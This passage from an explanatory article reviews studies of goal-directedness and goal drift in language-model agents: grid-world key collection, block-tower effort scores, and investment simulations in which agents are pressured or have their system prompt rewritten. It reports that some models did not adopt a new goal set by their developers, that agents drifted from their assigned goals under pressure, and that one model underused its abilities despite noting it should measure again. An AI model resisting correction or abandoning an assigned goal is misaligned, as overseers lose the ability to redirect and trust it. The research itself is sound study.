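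Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the agent's moves by replacing the model's internal values with those from a prompt that put the agent or the goal on a different square. This affected the choice of move only when they replaced the values in every layer at once, either at the symbols for the grid or just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The experiments were preliminary, but they show that being able to read the goal's location somewhere in the model doesn't guarantee being able to change it there. The prompt text is the only dependable place to change this model's goal.

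### How fully a model uses its abilities

A language model may fail at a prompted goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities for a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

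Unlike retained competence, GD compares a model with what the same model could achieve, so a model with poor abilities can still score 1.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% each time. The researchers also tested how well the model can measure by asking it, in a separate task, to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task.

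With five blocks, a tower averages 15 cm if the pair is chosen at random and 17.5 cm if it is the best pair. If a model's measuring errors imply that it could average 17.4 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm, then GD is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

In a second task, the model must work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it must also build the towers, while some of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it. In the fourth, it must also measure the blocks.

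Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so.

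Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and the researchers couldn't rule out that both were fully goal-directed. Gemini 1.5 Pro came next. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was the only task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their scores.

The measure assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one, and that the model knows how to combine the small tasks. The researchers' reading of the logs mostly supports the second assumption, and they found that the longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop. But they tested only eight models, all now old, on stacking at most five blocks, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

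### What stays the same when the prompt changes

Everitt and colleagues measured effort only toward the goal in the prompt. But companies also train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may train them to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be giving up some height to finish sooner, as an animal might give up some food to save energy. Its low score would then reflect a second goal that the prompt did not remove.

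The results give some support to the idea that effort is a lasting property of a model. Ranked by effort, the models stayed in roughly the same order across the four tasks, although the instructions differed. The order was also similar in a test of how often a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, with a few exceptions among the Gemini models. Prompts could change effort to some extent. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on the first task when told to "really go for it" and lower when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

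When a locked door blocked the grid agent's way and a key opened it, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but three quarters of those went toward the key. On the grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

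Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal given in the prompt. Alternatively, the model may have reasonably inferred that keys were worth collecting because the prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling the agent that the key is useless, and by replacing the key with an object that isn't associated with progress in games.

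Experiments with a simulated investment fund come closer to varying the goal while checking for a fixed preference. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told some agents to maximize profits and others to minimize emissions, then pressured them to do the opposite. All the agents drifted from their assigned goals to some degree, some toward profit and others toward lower emissions. A fixed preference for either goal would have caused drift in only one direction, so it can't fully explain the results. However, the amount of drift depended on which goal was competing, so the agents may still have had a weaker preference.

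None of these experiments compared differently trained copies of a model, so they can't show that training caused whatever persisted. The results also fit a more radical description, that the model has one permanent goal, to do what the prompt asks. A similar description fits the robot arm's policy and A*, and both still passed the test. But the description has practical consequences for a language model, because a model trained to comply may also have learned whose instructions to follow and when to refuse.

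### A scale on which being easily redirected counts against a system

Some researchers treat steadiness as the sign of a real goal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, includes a scale on which a system scores 1 out of 4 for purpose if it is "easily redirected or unstable" and 3 if it keeps its goal despite distractions. The scale also rates volition, and a system that acts only when prompted scores 0 on that part.

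*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the scale to help regulators judge how much oversight a system needs. It draws on the criteria that courts and philosophers use to infer intent, and scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average places the system at one of five levels. A system with 1 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.4, the second-highest level, so being easy to redirect doesn't rule out a high overall rating. Nobody has yet validated the scale.

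"Redirected" can refer to two different events, which may explain why this seems to contradict the retargetability test. A person in charge may replace the system's goal, or a distraction may draw the system away from a goal that is still in place. A good thermostat responds when someone turns the dial and also holds the set temperature when someone opens a window.

Chiappetta and Mahari's purpose score concerns the second event. They ask whether a system resists adversarial redirection, and give more credit for returning to the user's stated objective than for adopting the most recent goal. A system that changed its goal only when the user changed the objective could therefore score well on purpose and also pass the retargetability test. It could also score at least 3 points on volition, because that score rewards a system for starting its own subtasks and doesn't require it to choose its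 own final goal. The highest volition score, for "endogenous, self-directed agency", is harder to reconcile with a goal that always comes from outside.

### Changing the goal and putting it under pressure

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of redirection on newer models in the same investment simulation. The goal came from the *system prompt*, where developers set standing instructions, and the pressure came in later messages, such as complaints from investors. If an agent invests its whole budget, its drift is the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

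In the first test, the agents had to maximize profits for 30 steps under pressure to care about emissions. In the second, each model took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted from the original goal, and had 10 steps to return to it. In the third, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. They counted the change as successful if drift from the old goal averaged more than 0.8 over the next 10 steps.

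| Model | Pressure on a fixed goal | Taking over a run that had drifted | Rewritten system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | kept the goal | returned to the goal | adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | kept the goal | continued the drift | adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | kept the goal | usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | mostly adopted the new goal |
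| Qwen3-235B | kept the goal | continued the drift | kept the old goal |

GPT-5.1 was both steady and easy to redirect. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning resisted ordinary pressure but did not adopt a new goal from their developers. Menon and colleagues worry that agents with more resistance to drift may also be harder to correct. These two models give some reason for that worry, although GPT-5.1 shows that a model can resist drift and still be easy to correct. All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

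The third test does not fully isolate the change of goal. The rewritten prompt was followed by 15 steps of the agent's own work toward profit, and the pressure now favoured profit too. An agent that kept the old goal may not have detected the change, or may have given more weight to the record of its earlier steps than to its instructions. A cleaner test would compare this agent with one given the new prompt at the start of a fresh run.

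In some runs, agents had difficulty carrying out the new goal. Menon and colleagues also told agents in advance to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then maximize profits. When newer models took over a run from GPT-4o-mini 10 steps after the switch, most recognized that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the environmental stocks the fund already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. An observer who looked only at the whole portfolio would underestimate how far the other models had changed their aim.

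Researchers must also decide which text holds the goal before they can distinguish changing the goal from putting pressure on it. A language model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and the record of its own actions as one sequence of text, much as the thermostat's dial and sensor feed into the same comparison. In another experiment, the system prompt asked for profit and a user message immediately after it asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user.

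The researchers ran this conflict in only one direction, so Gemini may have favoured either the user or low emissions. If it favoured the user, a thief who could only send messages could redirect an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not one built on GPT-5.1. A developer who could rewrite the system prompt could redirect both.
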